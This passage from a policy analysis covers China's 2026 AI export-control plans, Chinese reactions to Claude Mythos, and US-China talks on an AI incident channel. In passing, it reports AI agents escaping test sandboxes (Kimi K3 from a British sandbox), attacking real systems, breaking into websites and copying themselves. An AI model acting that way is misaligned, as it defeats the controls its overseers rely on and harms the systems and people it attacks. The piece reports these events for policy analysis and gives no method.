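Success abroad also gives Beijing a reason to hold some models back. The Commerce Ministry began closed-door talks with companies in June 2026, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of Chinese AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may fund start-ups, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*, which relays a Reuters report. These ideas seem meant more to protect a valuable asset than to improve safety. They could keep a dangerous model away from foreigners, but they wouldn't require anyone to test it or improve its safeguards.

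The export controls the government proposed in October cover AI that writes malware or finds software vulnerabilities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) called them "not the end of open weight" in a headline, which suggests that most models will remain available to download.

For the models they do cover, though, export controls could limit open release, because publishing a model's weights makes it available in every country at once. This would be the closest China has come to a release rule based on a dangerous capability. But a company could presumably still offer the same model to customers inside China, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen would be covered only if it was also good at hacking.

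### Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos

Competition has also made Chinese officials more aware of danger. In his Davos speech in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang warned against unrestrained AI competition between countries. The warning served China's interests, since China was behind and the United States was restricting its access to chips, but he was also describing the same problem as the racing model.

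The announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 made the danger more concrete. Several Chinese actions followed, though their links to Mythos differ in strength:

| Date in 2026 | What Chinese officials did | Link to American AI |
|---|---|---|
| After April | Pushed companies to match Mythos | Direct, by Mint's account |
| June | Called for better testing and certification | Timing |
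| From June | Discussed limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models | Timing, but the talks concern Chinese models |
| 1 September | Asked for vigilance over models that escape tests and attack real systems | Closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents |
| 13 September | Published Chen Yixin's essay on AI dangers | Chen named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| October | Proposed export controls on AI with hacking abilities | Same type of danger, but Chinese models had these abilities too |

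Chen is the clearest case of an official naming Mythos as a threat. The evidence that Mythos led to the measures that might restrict Chinese developers is their timing and subject matter. Several other events in the same months could also have prompted them, including the attack on Hugging Face, Kimi K3's escape from a British sandbox and Z.ai's progress in hacking. Mythos probably helped make cyberattacks a priority, but officials might have arrived at the October proposal without it.

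Officials were thinking about more than hacking. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks that combine AI with biology. Fear of an American hacking model wouldn't explain the concern about biology.

The push to match Mythos shows that fear of a rival can also reduce caution. An official who wants a Chinese model to find the same flaws first has less reason to ask whether that model would obey its operators.

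### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

China and the United States held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second round never took place after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University.

Mythos may have helped restart the talks. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" over the previous month, a description that fits Mythos. After the first day of the summit, he said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. China's foreign ministry was vaguer, saying on 19 May that the presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch a government dialogue.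 CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* judged that AI and cyber competition got only "a light touch" at the summit.

A protocol that kept powerful models away from terrorists, as Bessent wants, would have to restrict what Chinese companies publish, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Beijing would then lose some of the influence that open models bring. This makes Bessent's aim harder to agree on than it sounds, even though terrorists threaten both governments and neither would have to limit its own research.

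In September Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led a round of talks on AI during trade consultations. Chinese state media described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi arrived in Washington a few days later.

The two governments' accounts of that summit largely agree. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a communication channel for AI-related incidents, and another round of talks in November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House announced the same things and added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term Xinhua didn't use.

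The White House also didn't say what counts as an incident. Stan reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Beijing may find that criterion awkward, since it already accuses Washington of defining national security too broadly. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, set another limit by saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

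### "Joint guardrails" and the November round

In New York in November, Bessent said that the United States wanted to use the coming summit in Shenzhen to build a channel for reporting risks and to compare methods of testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported that he said the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

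Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to create "joint guardrails". This was a notable change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. But he gave no details about the guardrails or when negotiators would draw them up, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

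Xinhua's account was more general. In it, Xi asked both sides to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This wording is compatible with guardrails but commits China to less.

The understanding on military AI that Bessent described has a similar weakness. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human involvement it requires. Even a precise agreement would cover the use of AI in war and would not change how developers train and test their models.

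It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were settling the agenda and participants.

Some observers think the talks mainly serve Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, told Reuters that China's goal in the three summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its calculations.

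There is little evidence yet that this pressure works. When Washington tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, Beijing threatened countermeasures and made no public concession on safety. A few days is too short to test McGuire's strategy fairly. But the strategy weakens as China makes better chips, and American pressure gives China more reason to make them.

### What an incident channel would need

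A working channel could still be useful without a broader agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely use would be after an AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A channel should work better for accidents, since a government has little reason to report an attack it ordered.

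Triolo thinks that before China and the United States could warn each other about serious AI incidents, both governments would need rules requiring AI companies to report such incidents to them. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, and probably assign technical staff to handle the warnings. China already has part of the reporting system, because companies there must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The closest equivalent in the United States is California's law, but a report to a state government may not quickly reach the federal officials who would warn Beijing.

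Rivalry also makes warnings risky for the country that gives them. An American official who explains how an agent escaped may reveal a weakness in an American model, or a training method that a Chinese company could copy. Triolo says that whether the channel survives tense times will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that China and the United States agree on shared terms for AI risks. This would be useful because the governments don't yet use the same name for the technology, and the Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety, security or the protection of Party rule. If Chinese officials used a channel between the two governments to report a wave of political deepfakes, American officials might take the next call less seriously,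 even if it concerned an AI agent that was copying itself.

CICIR's ties to the ministry could help, because the security services would have to accept any definition that officials used in a crisis. The ties could also be a problem, because the minister ranks political security first among AI risks. A list of shared terms would therefore be a good early test of whether Beijing will discuss loss of control separately from political content.

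### Training, releases and rules so far

Competition has changed how Chinese developers train their models. They adapt the models to Chinese chips, rent foreign chips, and work on hacking abilities that officials wanted them to match. The talks have had no comparable effect, and there is no public case of a Chinese developer stopping or redesigning a training run because of them.

The evidence on releases is less clear. Moonshot announced its limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the export-control proposal, but it had probably decided on them earlier. Z.ai's two-week delay came before the proposal, and nothing suggests it was related to the talks.

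Among the rules, the October proposal is the best candidate for a safety measure that rivalry helped produce. It would give Chinese companies a legal reason to check a model's hacking ability before sharing it abroad, though it would also keep a valuable capability under Chinese control. The dialogue has so far produced no published requirements for developers in either country. The American rule on access to chips through foreign data centres took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.
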